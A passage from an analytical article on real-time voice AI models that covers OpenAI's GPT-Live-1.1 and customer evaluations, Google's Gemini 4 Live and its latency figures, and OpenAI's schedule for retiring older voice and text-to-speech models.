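First place therefore belongs to the pair of models, and a company that follows OpenAI's advice and uses Luna for simple calls shouldn't assume that it will get the same result. Even a strong backend model can't correct every error. For example, if it receives a misheard name, it can't find the customer's record.

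The tool-use tests used a weaker setting, Terra at low effort. Speed and cost matter for an ordinary voice agent, so these tests are a better guide to one than a ranking obtained with OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

### Customers and independent measurements

The language-learning company Speak found in early evaluations that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. Language learners are hard for voice models to handle because they often pause mid-sentence to search for a word.

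The figure reflects the voice model more than its backend, but OpenAI doesn't identify the older systems or say how many lessons Speak compared. Any system can interrupt less by waiting longer, so to show that GPT-Live-1 times its replies better, Speak would also have to report how quickly the model replied once students had finished.

Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 to answer restaurants' phone calls and reported better call handling, but gave no figure. Its chief technology officer, Alex Levy, also said callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. That could make their requests easier to understand, but it also means the callers' behaviour changed along with the model.

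There is little independent evidence on GPT-Live. The most specific measurements, from Freight Technologies, imply a wait of more than two seconds, whereas OpenAI's Uberti and Malkani describe "sub-second responsiveness" as what people expect and what their system can deliver. Both could be right, since the delay depends on the connection and the caller's location. OpenAI's silent test showed that sending a session to a distant data centre can add delay at several points.

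Tau3's ranking also dates from September, and by November Phonic 1 was far ahead of GPT-Realtime-2 on τ-Voice. To tell whether GPT-Live or Phonic is ahead, a buyer would need scores for both from the same test, with the backend model named.

### GPT-Live-1.1

From 15 October, OpenAI let applications using GPT-Live have GPT-6 Luna answer set questions about the transcript while the caller was still talking. An application could check whether the caller wanted to cancel, for example, and open the right record before they finished. From 2 November, any organisation could use GPT-Live to make phone calls as well as answer them.

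At launch, OpenAI warned that GPT-Live could have a foreign accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. On 16 October it added nine voices for German, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-Live-1.1, to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and added it to the API on 19 November.

The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reports in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that GPT-Live-1.1 pronounces various languages better, recognises speech more accurately, and keeps its accent and voice more consistent when it changes language. Phoenix New Media (凤凰网), in *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), relays OpenAI's statement that the model is more reliable with letters and digits and follows instructions better.

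These are OpenAI's descriptions, and neither article includes test scores. The company made similar promises about letters and digits for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and GPT-Realtime-2.1, so developers should still have the agent read order numbers back until a test such as *τ-Elicitation* covers the new model.

OpenAI introduced standby for both GPT-Live models at the same time. A developer can set it to begin after 5 to 60 seconds of silence. The model then stops computing until someone speaks, but the connection stays open. GPT-Live-1.1 still can't take images or video directly.

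### Google's Gemini 4 Live

Google released Gemini 4 Live, its newest conversational model, on 2 December 2026. It starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for Gemini 3.8 Live, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026). Google had introduced the older model less than three months earlier, in September, according to McNeal.

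The 0.39-second gap is about twice as long as the typical gap between human speakers. GPT-Realtime-2 took more than a second in Artificial Analysis's November measurements, but the two figures come from different tests, and the first sound may be only a preamble. Developers can adjust how much Gemini 4 Live thinks, so a fair comparison uses delay and accuracy measured at the same setting.

Google also has an advantage in video input, which neither GPT-Realtime-2 nor GPT-Live accepts. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a summary of Google's model card, lists audio, images, video and text as inputs. A caller could keep a camera on a router while following Gemini 4 Live's directions.

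The model has the same 128,000-token context window as GPT-Realtime-2, and its knowledge cutoff, January 2025, is a few months later. Despite its name, it builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, with some abilities from a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Li and Crew advertise more than 2,000 voices, and AlternativeTo also lists a feature that copies a particular voice.

Google put the model in its Gemini app, Search and its API, so it competes with both ChatGPT's voice feature and OpenAI's developer products. In the first days after the release, there was little evidence of how well it completes a customer's request.

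### Where the May models stand

None of the three models from May appears on OpenAI's list of planned retirements, in the version of 18 November 2026. Two of them are no longer the company's newest option for their main job:

| Model of May 2026 | Newer OpenAI model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | GPT-Realtime-2.1, or GPT-Live-1.1 for full-duplex conversation | None announced |
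| GPT-Realtime-Translate | No direct successor | None announced |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | GPT-Live-Transcribe | None announced |

OpenAI says GPT-Live can also translate live, but still directs developers to the translation sessions it introduced in May. OpenAI will close an older endpoint for translating audio, `/v1/audio/translations`, on 26 February 2027, and names the live translation endpoint as its replacement.

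OpenAI will shut down the older voice models gpt-realtime and gpt-realtime-mini on 20 January 2027. GPT-Realtime-1.5 isn't on the shutdown list. OpenAI recommends GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its mini version as replacements rather than GPT-Live, which suggests that it intends to keep its turn-based models for some time.

The retirements also affect apps that only read text aloud. OpenAI will shut down its three text-to-speech models, including gpt-4o-mini-tts, on 6 January 2027 and recommends GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as the replacement. The travel app that announces a gate change would then use a conversational model, even if passengers never reply to it.

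OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act sooner. It gave exactly six months' notice for gpt-realtime. If it announced the retirement of GPT-Realtime-2 in December 2026, the model would normally remain available until June 2027.

Developers may not want to rely on the full six months. On the same list, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have only three months between notice and shutdown, and the text-to-speech models have 14 weeks. An application can regularly request OpenAI's list of models, which includes a `shutdown_date` field for models with a planned retirement, and warn its developers when a date appears.
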